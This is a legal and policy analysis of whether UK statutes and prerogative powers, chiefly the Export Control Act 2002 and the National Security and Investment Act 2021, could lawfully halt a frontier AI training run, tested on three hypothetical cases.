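# Could UK law stop a frontier AI training run? Export controls, investment screening and emergency powers

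## What a stop order needs, and three cases to test it on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer produces one through a training run, a continuous computation that lasts weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, so a minister who wanted a company to halt a run would have to find the authority in laws that Parliament passed for other purposes. There are four serious candidates. The Export Control Act 2002 covers the movement of sensitive goods and technology. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine takeovers and similar deals. Cyber security rules bind the operators of essential services, and a bill of 2025–26 would extend them to larger data centres. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary law in an emergency, but only where existing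 law falls short. Below, a "stop order" means any legally binding instruction to halt a training run or not to start one.

Ministers have so far made requests of AI companies but issued no orders. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was heading towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He asked the companies to be open and offered them a government body's help in evaluating their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Twelve days earlier, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including weak controls on training and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment (putting a model to use).

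### What there is to stop

A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are close to random when a training run begins. The chips process a batch of training data, measure how far the model's output differs from the data, adjust every weight slightly, and repeat this many thousands of times. The job is too big for one chip, so thousands work in step, and one fault can stop them all. Developers therefore save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips in 2024, counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, or between eight and nine a day.

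So stopping is technically easy. A company that obeys a stop order pays for idle chips and loses time, but it keeps the training done up to the last checkpoint. The checkpoint also makes a halted run easy to resume, on the same machines or on any others with enough capacity and a copy of it.

The most direct order would forbid the computation and bind whoever runs it. A minister could also target the computation's inputs, by forbidding a supplier to deliver chips, a power company to provide electricity or a data centre to keep renting out space. Suppliers may have less reason than the developer to fight the government. But a developer whose chips are already installed needs no further delivery, and cutting the power to a shared data centre would shut down its other customers too. A third kind of order could ban movement, such as sending training code to another site or carrying the weights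 out of the country. This would halt a run only if the run depended on that movement. A company with its staff, code and chips in one building could obey the ban and keep training.

### Why a minister's word is not enough

In November 1762 Nathan Carrington and three other royal messengers, acting on a warrant from Lord Halifax, a Secretary of State, broke into the house of John Entick, a writer whom the government suspected of sedition. They searched it for four hours and took hundreds of charts and pamphlets. The London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* recounts how Entick sued them for trespass and how the legal questions came before Lord Camden in the Court of Common Pleas in 1765. Camden found no statute or precedent that allowed a minister to issue such a warrant, and Entick won. The messengers' side had also pleaded state necessity. *The Property of Every Man is Sacred*, a summary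 of the case, quotes Camden's reply that the common law "does not understand that kind of reasoning".

The case still stands for the rule that the state may do only what the law authorises, while a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid. If a minister with no statutory power writes to an AI developer demanding a halt, the letter is legally a request, not a stop order, and the developer may carry on. If officials then enter the building and switch off the machines, they are liable for trespass, as Carrington was, and the gravity of the danger is no defence by itself. A request may still work, since few large companies want a quarrel with a government.

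Ministers hold some powers that no Act gave them, known as the royal prerogative. This is what remains of the monarch's own authority, and ministers now mostly exercise it themselves or direct its use through their advice to the King, for example to make treaties and send troops abroad. Its limits are unclear, and *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (Torrance, 2023) sets out two rival definitions. For the constitutional theorist A.V. Dicey, it covered everything the executive can lawfully do without an Act, including ordinary acts such as signing contracts and hiring staff. For the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, it covered only what the Crown alone can do. The choice between them makes little difference to a training run, because the freedom to sign a contract with an AI company, which anyone has, includes no right to order the company to turn off its computers.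 The Ram doctrine, from a 1945 memorandum by the government's chief legislative drafter, doesn't help much either. It holds that a minister may use any power the Crown has unless statute rules it out, but it doesn't give the Crown any new powers.

The better argument for the prerogative is based on its use in emergencies. In 1982, two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the government used the prerogative to requisition British merchant ships, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*. In the *Burmah Oil* case, which concerned oil installations that British forces destroyed ahead of an advancing enemy, Lord Reid accepted that the government could do in an emergency what the conduct of war required. Torrance quotes a Ministry of Justice view from 2009 that ministers might need the prerogative in place of the Civil Contingencies Act in extreme and urgent circumstances, for a strictly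 limited time. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the old power to defend the realm might apply if a training run threatened catastrophe within hours and no statute could work in time.

The government would face two obstacles if it used the royal prerogative to stop a training run. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), a dispute over a London hotel that the War Office had taken over in wartime, the House of Lords held that where Parliament has put a power into statute, the Crown must use the statute and not the prerogative. A developer would say that Parliament has already legislated for exports, investment and emergencies, so a minister must use those Acts or nothing. The government could answer that none of them mentions training runs, so none displaces the prerogative here. But it would then have to show that the prerogative already covers private computing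 in peacetime, because Lord Diplock said in 1965 that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for the courts to broaden it. The examples the government could offer concern ships, armies and enemy trade.

No court has ruled on a training run. Governments have said that nobody can draw up a complete list of prerogative powers, so a judge could not look up the answer in one. Even so, a minister relying only on the prerogative would probably lose unless the court was willing to compare the danger to war.

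### Acts, statutory instruments and directions

That leaves statute. An Act of Parliament is a bill that has passed through both Houses (or, exceptionally, the Commons alone) and received royal assent. Courts interpret Acts but cannot strike them down. Parliament could ban large training runs in an Act, but it more often gives ministers a power to write the detailed rules later, in a statutory instrument. For example, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content, though ministers had made none by October 2026 (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). A power with that focus looks like a poor basis for stopping a run that is dangerous for some other reason.

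A statutory instrument binds everyone it describes, much as an Act does. Unlike an Act, it is open to attack in court if the minister has gone beyond the power that Parliament gave. It also has to go through Parliament by one of two main routes, and the choice between them matters a good deal when time is short:

- Under the negative procedure the minister signs the instrument and lays it before Parliament, and it stands unless either House votes it down, normally within 40 days. By convention ministers leave 21 days before such an instrument takes effect, but they can cut this short if they explain why.
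- Under the affirmative procedure both Houses must vote in favour. Usually they vote on a draft, before anything takes effect, and that tends to take weeks. Some Acts allow an urgent version, in which the instrument takes effect at once and lapses unless both Houses approve it within a fixed period.

In either case Parliament can normally accept or reject the text but not amend it. The parent Act fixes the route.

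A direction is a narrower instrument, a binding instruction from a minister to a named organisation. It too needs an Act behind it, which will say when the minister may give one and to whom. Parliament does not usually vote on individual directions, so an official could in principle draft and send one the same day, subject to any duty to consult or give notice first. A direction is the legal form closest to what people imagine when they talk of the government "stopping" a run. A statutory instrument is better suited to general rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size without a licence.

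### The AI Security Institute tests by consent

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its main work is to test frontier models before and after release. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so it is part of the civil service and not a separate regulator with its own statute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and that only legislation would change this. They describe how fragile the voluntary arrangement proved in the autumn of 2026, when the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka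 Narayan, confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. British law played no part in the interruption or in its end. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also pointed out that, because the work is voluntary, nothing guarantees any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

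It is not entirely clear whether ministers want powers to compel AI companies. In October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the amendment as letting the government inspect AI companies and require tests of their models where they supply essential services. The bill was still not law at the end of November. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. His reason, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), was that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it made such rules alone. Compulsory testing would in any case fall short of a stop order, because a company can hand over one model for testing while it trains the next.

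### How much frontier training happens in Britain

Probably little frontier training takes place in the UK. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the firms behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Smith goes further, saying that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. The exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner, but its models may be trained elsewhere. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes training across multiple data centres without giving their locations. Still, people who design and supervise frontier models work in London, within reach of a British order.

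Computing capacity supports the same conclusion. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a third of the number Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British firm Nscale announced plans for a private machine with more than 23,000 chips at Loughton in Essex. It could train a serious model, but it would be small compared with the largest American sites, which have hundreds of thousands of chips.

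### Three cases

A stop order could therefore be needed for quite different arrangements of people and machines. Three hypothetical cases, each with a 100-day training run, cover the main arrangements.

| | Developer | Location of the chips | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A British company | Its own cluster in England | Nothing |
| Case 2 | A British company with staff in London | Rented computers in the United States | Code and commands go out; the weights may never enter Britain |
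| Case 3 | A foreign company | A rented data centre in Britain | Code comes in; the weights go out, at the latest when the run ends |

In Case 1, the company, its directors and its machines are all within reach of an English court. The case is still awkward because laws on exports and acquisitions apply only when something leaves the country or someone buys something, and neither happens here.

In case 2 a minister can give orders to the company and its London staff but cannot in practice control the American data centre. The wording of the statute matters here because courts presume that an Act applies only within the United Kingdom unless Parliament has shown that it intended the Act to apply abroad. In case 3 the developer may have no office or employee in Britain, but the building, the power supply and the company that rents out the space are all here, so an order to the landlord may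 be more effective than one to the developer.

### Five questions for every power

1. What triggers the power? Some need a sale or an export, others a threat to national security or an emergency. Without the trigger the minister has no power at all, however dangerous the run.
2. Whom does it bind? It might be the developer, its staff, its suppliers or the owner of the data centre, and a foreign company may fall outside it.
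3. Which acts can it forbid? A power over the movement of weights is worth little against a computation that stays where it is.
4. How fast does it work, and how long does it last? If an order takes six weeks to arrange, 42 of the 100 days have gone. If it lapses after 30 days and the minister cannot renew it, the developer restarts from a checkpoint and finishes on about day 130.
5. What penalty backs it? A developer might treat a modest fine as one more cost of a very expensive run. It would find a prison sentence for its directors, or a court injunction, much harder to budget for.

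## Using the Export Control Act 2002 against a training run

An official looking for authority to stop a run would probably start with the export laws, because they already cover software and know-how as well as weapons. The *Export Control Act 2002* lets the Secretary of State make control orders, which are statutory instruments that ban certain movements of goods and technology or require a licence for them. The Act replaced the export powers in a 1939 wartime law. The Department of Trade and Industry's explanatory notes to the Act trace the reform to Sir Richard Scott's 1996 inquiry into defence exports to Iraq. Scott criticised the old law because Parliament did not scrutinise the orders ministers made under it, and because it did not indicate the purpose of export controls. The 2002 Act addresses both complaints, and how it does so largely determines what a minister could do about AI.

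### Four kinds of control

Section 1 of the Act lets the government impose export controls, which ban taking physical goods out of the United Kingdom or require a licence to do so. An order under this section could keep chips, servers or a disk of model weights in the country.

Section 2 allows transfer controls and matters most for AI. It defines technology as information, including information in software, that is capable of use in developing, producing or using goods or software, or in an activity "of any other kind whatsoever". Model weights fit that definition comfortably. So does training code, and so does an engineer's note on why last night's run crashed. A transfer can happen by any means, including speech. The minister may control transfers:

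- out of the United Kingdom, whoever makes them
- between people or places abroad, if a "United Kingdom person" makes or controls the transfer
- between people or places inside the UK, if there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad
- into the UK, if a United Kingdom person makes or controls the transfer and there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.

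A United Kingdom person is a British national, a Scottish partnership or a body incorporated in the UK. The British subsidiary of an American company therefore qualifies, but its parent does not.

Section 3 allows controls on technical assistance outside the UK, which means services provided or used in connection with developing, producing or using goods or technology. It covers both the provider and anyone who arranges for somebody else to provide the service. Section 4 allows trade controls on buying, selling, hiring, lending or moving goods, and on activities that facilitate these transactions. The minister may use either section only for controls "corresponding to or connected with" export or transfer controls.

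### Reasons, votes and penalties

Under section 5, the minister can make an order only for an approved reason, such as carrying out an international obligation. Otherwise, the goods or technology must fall within the Schedule at the end of the Act, which covers military items and anything whose export, transfer or use is "capable of having" a listed consequence. The Schedule groups these consequences under five headings: national security, regional stability and internal conflict, weapons of mass destruction, breaches of international law and human rights, and terrorism and crime.

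The bar is low, because the minister making the order decides whether a consequence is possible, and an indirect consequence is enough. A minister who feared that a new model would help criminals break into hospital computers could rely on the crime heading, or on the national security heading, where the table names the United Kingdom. Other parts of the table fit domestic dangers less well, because the Schedule defines "country" to exclude the UK. Unrest inside Britain would come under the stability heading only if Britain counted as a "region of the world", and mass unemployment would be hard to place under any heading.

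Under section 6, an order that expires within 12 months is exempt from section 5, so the minister does not need a consequence from the table. In effect, this restores something like the open-ended power of 1939 for up to a year. The order can take effect as soon as the minister signs it, but under section 13 it lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days.

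An ordinary control order goes through the negative procedure and needs no expiry date, so it is the easier route when the table clearly covers the danger. The 12-month order is useful when the danger falls outside the table, or when the minister wants to avoid arguing in court about whether the table covers it.

The exemption is also narrow, because section 6 disapplies only section 5. The definitions in sections 1 to 4 still apply, as does the rule that trade and technical assistance controls must be linked to export or transfer controls. A minister can use a 12-month order to control transfers for almost any reason, but cannot use it to control anything other than exports, transfers, technical assistance abroad or trade in goods.

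Section 7 lets an order create offences punishable by up to 10 years in prison, up from a maximum of seven before the Act, according to the Department of Trade and Industry. The government's index of bulletins for exporters, *Notices to exporters*, lists one from 2026 about a director jailed for an illegal export. An order can also require people to keep records and hand over information, which would at least give the government more information about a run.

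Section 8 protects the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, the publication of information, and the passing on of information that is already public. An order may interfere with these activities only as far as the minister judges necessary, after considering the freedom at stake. A developer that expected a ban on moving its weights could try to escape it by publishing them online before the order took effect. The minister would then have to explain why restricting public information was still necessary.

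### Training is a use, and the Act controls transfers

Despite its title, the Export Control Act 2002 can restrict some activity inside Britain. If a laboratory in Manchester plans to give a sensitive design to a visiting engineer who will fly home with it a week later, section 2(2)(c) lets the minister ban the handover in Manchester as well as the export. Section 4 covers hiring and moving goods and is not expressly limited to cross-border deals. An order could therefore lawfully criminalise some dealings between two companies in England.

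But a training run is a different kind of act, in which the developer uses chips and code to produce weights. The Act often mentions use, but only to identify the goods or technology that an order covers. For example, the minister may describe goods by what people can do with them, and may control technology because its "transfer or use" could harm national security. The order then bans the transfer. A minister could therefore forbid anyone to send a dangerous piece of training code to Paris because running it would be dangerous, but the Act gives the minister no power to forbid anyone to run it.

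Government lawyers might argue that training is a series of transfers. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange numbers, and section 2 covers transfers from one "place" in the UK to another. On a literal reading, each exchange moves technology between places, and the minister could ban it if someone may use the technology abroad. A court would probably reject this argument. The Act's own example of an unusual transfer is speech, which still involves one person telling another something, but a company whose machines pass numbers between neighbouring racks isn't telling anyone anything. If that counted as a transfer, so would the ordinary operation of every computer in the country. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in favour of the accused, and this one could carry 10 years in prison.

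The argument is stronger if the developer splits the run between sites, as Google did when training Gemini 2.5. A developer that used one cluster in Essex and another in Bristol would be sending weight updates from one part of England to another, which is a transfer between places in ordinary English. The minister would still need reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.

The Act's looser wording is also a weak basis for banning a training run. Section 2 allows provision "in connection with" transfer controls, and section 7 allows "incidental" and "supplementary" provision. A ban on training is perhaps incidental to a ban on exporting the weights, since a model that nobody has trained cannot leak abroad. But it would be much broader than the transfer control it is meant to support, unlike an incidental measure such as a duty to log each copy of the weights. It would make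 the transfer control pointless and give ministers a power over domestic industry that Parliament did not mention.

### Does sending code to a cloud host count?

The government has a stronger case under the Act when a developer rents computers abroad, because the developer has to send its training code to them. Sending code from London to a data centre in Virginia transfers it from a place in the UK to a place outside it, and the Act does not require a human recipient. The developer might argue that the code is encrypted, that the host's staff cannot read it, and that it has therefore only stored its own property elsewhere. The wording favours the government, since section 2 depends on where the technology goes, not on who reads it. However, no court has decided the point, and a judge might hesitate to treat a company's private storage as a transfer to anyone.

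If both ends of the transfer are in Britain, the minister also needs reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad. "The technology" here means the code that the developer sends to the host, not the model that will exist 100 days later. A developer that wrote its code for one cluster in Essex could say there is no reason to expect anyone to run it elsewhere. A company with offices in several countries would find this hard to maintain, and "may" sets a low threshold.

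Code coming into Britain is harder to control under the Act. Section 2 covers inward transfers only if a United Kingdom person makes or controls them. A foreign company that uploads its code to a British data centre from its headquarters abroad is outside the Act, even if everyone involved knows what the code is for.

The United States has recently addressed remote access by controlling chip deliveries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aimed at companies headquartered in countries of concern that train advanced models on American chips located in other countries. The rule requires a licence to send the chips to overseas data centres that supply those companies with significant amounts of computing. British export law would also lead a minister to control chip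 deliveries, which would do nothing about chips that had already arrived.

### Does hiring chips count?

Under section 4 of the Act, hiring goods counts as acquiring them, and letting them out counts as disposing of them. A developer that leases a whole cluster for six months falls within those words fairly easily. Many cloud customers are harder to fit, because they buy computing by the hour on machines they never see, and the host may move their work from one chip to another. A developer buying computing this way would call it a service, and trade controls apply to goods. The government could reply that section 4 also covers activities connected with the acquisition of goods, and that the host bought the chips in order to rent out computing, but this reading stretches the words a long way.

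Even a plain lease is hard to control if it predates the order. If the developer signed in January and the order takes effect in March, the developer has already acquired the chips. The minister could try to ban the host from continuing to let them out, but "disposal" suggests handing something over, which the host did in January. A ban on renewals would be legally safer, but it would not stop a run that finishes before the lease expires.

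Another question is whether a purely domestic hire can have the required link to an export or transfer control. The government's best case starts with section 3, where Parliament confined technical assistance controls to assistance outside the UK. It put no such limit on trade controls. Section 4(8) lets the minister control acts abroad only if a United Kingdom person does them or controls the person who does. That condition makes sense if trade controls can cover acts in the UK regardless of who does them. A control on renting would also be linked to the export control, because it would stop a foreign company that cannot get a licence to take chips out of Britain from getting much the same benefit by renting them here.

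The developer would cite the Department of Trade and Industry's notes on the Act. The department expected ministers to use trade controls on overseas deals in military and paramilitary equipment and goods under arms embargoes. It did not expect them to control goods that stayed within a single overseas country, which makes a control on goods that stay in a single English building look odd. But the notes only record what the government had in mind in 2002. Parliament never endorsed them, and they can't narrow the Act's clear wording. A court might accept the government's argument in case 3, where the customer is foreign. The argument is much weaker in case 1, because a British company using British chips at home is not getting round any export control.

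The link must also be to a control under section 1 or 2, or under EU rules that still apply because of Northern Ireland. Since December 2025, Great Britain's export controls on AI chips have been in the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, which the UK inherited from the EU, so on a strict reading they do not count. The minister could fix this, but only by adding an export control on the same chips to the new order.

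### A British company is easier to reach abroad

In case 1 a British company trains on its own cluster in England, so the Act barely applies. If the company means to sell the model abroad, the minister might have reason to believe that someone will use the weights there, and could then forbid staff to pass them to each other. In theory the ban could extend to talking about the run. But the code is already on the machines, so training would continue. The company could also keep the weights in England, let foreign customers send questions to the model over the internet, and argue that no one will use the technology abroad. It is an open question whether a customer in Paris would then be using the weights in France or in England.

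A trade control could stop new chips from reaching the cluster. Hardware fails during a long run, so a developer without spares would gradually lose capacity. But any sensible developer keeps spares, and 100 days is probably too short for the shortage to matter.

In Case 2, the same company instead rents computers in America, and its engineers send code and commands there from London. Each message leaves the UK, so a transfer control can cover it. A control can also cover copying the company's weights between American sites, because a United Kingdom person is making the transfer. The Act also covers transferring the weights back to the UK if there is reason to believe that someone may use them abroad.

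Section 3 might go further still. Renting out computers is a service, which the developer uses to develop technology. A British company that arranges for an American host to provide that service is, on the Act's wording, participating in technical assistance outside the UK. An order could therefore forbid British companies to arrange computing abroad for training runs above a certain size, which would come very close to a ban on training abroad. The objection is that "technical assistance" usually means expertise. The example in the Department of Trade and Industry's notes is repairing equipment for an overseas weapons programme, and a judge may doubt that renting out a machine is assistance of that kind. The definition is still wide enough to give the government a real argument.

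The Act therefore reaches a British company training in America more readily than the same company training at home. The difference is greatest before the run starts, when the company still has to send its code and sign a contract. Once the run is under way, the American host can continue it without breaking British law, unless the host is acting under the British company's control. Otherwise, the ban would catch only new commands and fixes. A British company with an American parent could also hand the whole project to the parent, which is not a United Kingdom person, but only if the parent already had the code or got it before the order took effect.

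### What the current rules cover

The powers above are much wider than the rules ministers have made under them. The main instrument is *The Export Control Order 2008*, which came into force in April 2009. Its article 10 is the nearest thing in current export law to a direction against an AI developer. It bars a person from transferring software or technology to anyone else in the UK without a licence if they know that it is intended for purposes connected with weapons of mass destruction, or if the Secretary of State has told them that it is or may be. The person must also know, or have been told by the Secretary of State, that it may be used abroad.

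A minister could meet both conditions with a letter, without a new order or a vote in Parliament. If a British company was about to send code for a bioweapons design model to a rented data centre in Slough, such a letter could make the transfer illegal the same day. It would not help against an ordinary frontier model, because a general-purpose model is not *intended* for weapons purposes just because it might help a terrorist make a pathogen. Article 10 also does not forbid anyone to run the code once it has reached Slough. The government's guidance on *Supplementary WMD end-use controls* adds that people need a licence to provide technical assistance for any activity related to such weapons, but this requirement is limited by purpose in the same way.

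A newer power, which comes from sanctions law and not the 2002 Act, works in a similar way. Since 13 May 2026 the government has been able to require a licence for exports of unlisted goods and technology by telling the exporter that the items may end up in a sanctioned country, as Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) explains. This could hold up an export of model weights that seemed to be bound for Russia, but not the training run that produced them.

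Most day-to-day export control relies on lists. The government publishes them together as the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which covers military items and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The recent additions show ministers moving towards AI hardware:

- In April 2024 new entries covered quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, 3D-printing equipment and advanced materials, as *NTE 2024/04*, a bulletin to exporters, sets out.
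- In March 2025 the government gave notice of further changes, including an entry aimed at the chips best suited to AI training. O'Connor (2025), in *NTE 2025/06*, reproduces the notice. The amending regulations came into force on 20 May, according to *NTE 2025/13* (2025).
- In December 2025 the government moved these controls into the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. In the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), entry 3A501a16 covers advanced chips and 4A507 covers computers that contain them.
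- In November 2026 ministers laid regulations that update the controls on "advanced computing technologies" and chipmaking equipment, due in force on 1 December. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reproduces the official notice.

Northern Ireland follows the EU's export control list. The European Commission added some advanced computing chips to that list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

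Model weights do not appear to be on any control list. None of the additions that the Export Control Joint Unit itemised for December 2025 covers them, and no title in *Notices to exporters*, which goes back to 2019, mentions AI models, weights or training. Training itself could hardly be listed, because the lists describe things and training is an activity.

Existing entries might still catch some weights indirectly, but the definitions in the *UK Strategic Export Control List* are tighter than the one in the Act. Software means programmes, which are sequences of instructions, while weights are numbers that a programme reads. Technology means specific information "necessary" for developing, producing or using goods or software. Weights may well be necessary for using the software that runs a model, but this helps the government only if the list controls technology for that software. The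 weights of a model trained specifically to design a listed missile part might qualify, but those of a general chatbot wouldn't. The chip entries don't help either, since the chips stay where they are in all three cases and export controls, if anything, keep more of them in Britain.

### A 12-month order against case 3

A minister who wanted to act against a foreign company's run in a rented British data centre would therefore need a new order. Suppose the run starts on 1 February 2027 and the government takes four weeks to learn of it, take advice and draft an order, which would be fairly quick. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) records that the government announced its planned changes to the lists on 23 October 2026, 39 days before they were due to take effect. There is usually also a wait between a minister signing an order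 and the order coming into force. The minister signed *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* on 7 March and they came into force on 1 April. A 12-month order can skip that wait, but the government still has to draft it. The dates below assume that both Houses rise for Easter on 25 March and return on 12 April.

| Date | Day of the run | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 | The foreign developer starts training |
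| 1 March | 29 | The minister signs the order, which takes effect at once |
| 25 March | 53 | Parliament rises, with 25 of the 40 days gone |
| 12 April | 71 | Parliament returns and the count resumes |
| 26 April | 85 | The order lapses at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved it |
| 11 May | 100 | The run ends |
| 29 February 2028 | – | An approved order expires, at the latest |

The recess helps the minister, because the order can last 57 days without a vote. What the order can contain matters more. Under the Act it could, for training runs above a stated size:

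- ban anyone from sending weights or checkpoints out of the UK without a licence
- ban anyone from sending out other information about the run, such as logs, error reports and test results
- ban transfers of the same material between sites in Britain, where there is reason to believe that someone may use it abroad
- impose an export control on the chips and, linked to it, a ban on new leases of them to foreign developers
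- require the data centre's owner to keep records and report on the run
- make any breach a crime with up to 10 years in prison.

It could not contain the one sentence the minister actually wants, which is that nobody may continue the run.

The ban on exporting logs might disrupt the run most. A foreign developer with no staff in Britain supervises the run from abroad, and Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that it should expect several interruptions a day. If no information may leave the building, the developer's engineers cannot see what has gone wrong. The data centre's owner is in Britain and controls the network connection, so it might cut the connection to avoid any risk of prosecution. The run could then stop at the next serious fault.

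The run would not stay stopped for long. The developer could fly a dozen engineers to Britain, or hire some here, to read the logs on site. Their colleagues abroad could keep sending instructions, because the Act does not cover a foreign company's transfers into the UK. The ban on logs would also need to satisfy section 8 for any messages that counted as ordinary scientific communication. The ban on new leases would not cover the existing lease. So the run might lose some days, or perhaps a couple of weeks, but it would still finish in May or June.

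The order would then leave the company with a finished model in a British data centre and no right to take it home. The company could try serving foreign customers from Britain, since only the model's answers would leave the country. The Act defines technology broadly enough to cover those answers, but a ban that stopped them could also catch a great deal of ordinary internet traffic. The minister would do better to offer a licence to export the weights, with conditions such as letting the AI Security Institute test the model first. If the conditions had little to do with exports, a court might find that the minister had used the power for the wrong purpose.

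Without a licence, the weights might have to stay in Britain until the end of February 2028, more than nine months after the run finished. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value in that time. A foreign company that expected this would not rent the data centre, so the order is better at deterring training runs than at stopping one already under way, though it would deter only companies that needed to take the weights out of Britain.

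The minister could not easily make the arrangement permanent, because a permanent ban would need a reason from the Schedule. Section 6 lets ministers amend or re-enact earlier control orders without meeting section 5 again, provided they do not tighten the controls, but it excludes 12-month orders. Nothing in the Act expressly prevents a second 12-month order, but it would need its own vote in both Houses, and the model would already exist by then.

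## Using the National Security and Investment Act 2021 against a training run

The export laws give a minister no power to ban the use of chips and code. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is worded broadly enough for such a ban, because an order under it may require a person "to do, or not to do, particular things". But it would be hard to get as far as an order, because the Act's powers start from a trigger event, which is the moment when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. The Act, whose main powers came into force on 4 January 2022, lets the government examine a takeover, a share purchase or an asset sale for risks to national security, and then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or undo it. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office examines the deals, and in recent cases the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, has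 made the orders.

### Gaining control of a company or an asset

Under section 8 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a person gains control of a company if:

- their shareholding rises from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from below 75% to 75% or more
- their share of the voting rights crosses one of the same lines
- they acquire enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs
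- they acquire a right or interest that enables them "materially to influence" its policy, and they had no such influence before.

The Act does not define material influence. Ministers must publish a statement of how they expect to use the call-in power. The current one, the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement of May 2024, gives the example of an investor who buys a minority stake in an energy supplier. The stake is too small to cross the 25% threshold, but it comes with the right to appoint a director. AI developers raise large sums from investors, so a developer's latest funding round could easily be a trigger event.

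The rules on assets are wider. Section 7 covers land, movable property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as source code, algorithms, databases and software. A data centre is land, a rack of chips is movable property, and model weights are information with commercial value. Almost everything used in or produced by a training run, except the staff, can therefore qualify. Land and movable property abroad, and information anywhere, qualify only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there.

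Under section 9, a person can gain control of an asset without buying it outright. They need only acquire a right or interest "in, or in relation to" the asset that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used.

### The tests for call-in and for orders

A call-in is the government's formal decision to examine a trigger event. The minister can call in a deal on suspicion alone, but needs much stronger grounds to impose lasting terms on it.

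| Step | What the minister must believe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Call-in | A reasonable suspicion that a trigger event has happened or is planned, and that it may create a risk to national security | The examination begins |
| Interim order | A reasonable view that the order is necessary and proportionate to prevent, reverse or mitigate action that might prejudice the examination or its outcome | Binding terms until the examination ends |
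| Final order | That it is more likely than not that a trigger event has happened or is planned, and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it; and a reasonable view that the terms are necessary and proportionate to deal with that risk | Binding terms with no fixed end date, unless the order sets one |

The Act does not define national security, and the UK government's statement says this is deliberate. The statement mentions disruption to critical infrastructure and the chance that hostile actors will build up their capabilities. These risks would easily cover a model that could help someone break into the power grid's control systems, but it would be hard, if not impossible, to extend them to mass job losses among accountants.

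Under the statement, ministers examine British buyers as well as foreign ones, since a British company with poor information security can also be a risk. They assess a completed deal by the risk it poses when they decide, rather than when it was made. Chips that seemed harmless when a company bought them in 2025 could therefore look dangerous in 2027.

Under section 2 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the minister may call in each trigger event only once, within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of the event. The Act does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. For deals completed between that date and the start of the Act, a transitional rule counts the five years from 4 January 2022, so the period ends on 3 January 2027. On 1 March 2027, the minister could call in deals going back only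 to the beginning of March 2022. The five-year limit has exceptions, chiefly for deals that the buyer was legally required to notify but completed without approval.

### A company that trains with what it owns

The obvious objection is that starting a training run does not change who controls anything. No shares change hands and no one acquires a new right. The company runs its own code on its own chips, and the definition of a trigger event in section 5 does not cover the dangerous use of things a company already controls.

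The Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind, then a London start-up, in January 2014. The purchase would otherwise have been a trigger event, since it gave an American company full control of what became Britain's leading AI laboratory. But it happened more than six and a half years before the earliest date the Act can reach, so ministers cannot call it in, however dangerous DeepMind's next model looks. If DeepMind trained a model on machines it had owned since 2019, the government would have no power under the Act to intervene.

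The government would have to look for a later deal. The Act applies when "a person" gains control, and companies in the same group are separate legal persons. If Google gave its British subsidiary a new right to use a cluster belonging to another Google company, the subsidiary would gain the use of an asset. Section 9 has no exemption for transfers inside a group. Google could reply that nothing of substance had changed, because the same parent controlled both companies throughout. That would be a good argument against finding a risk to national security, but a weaker one against finding a trigger event.

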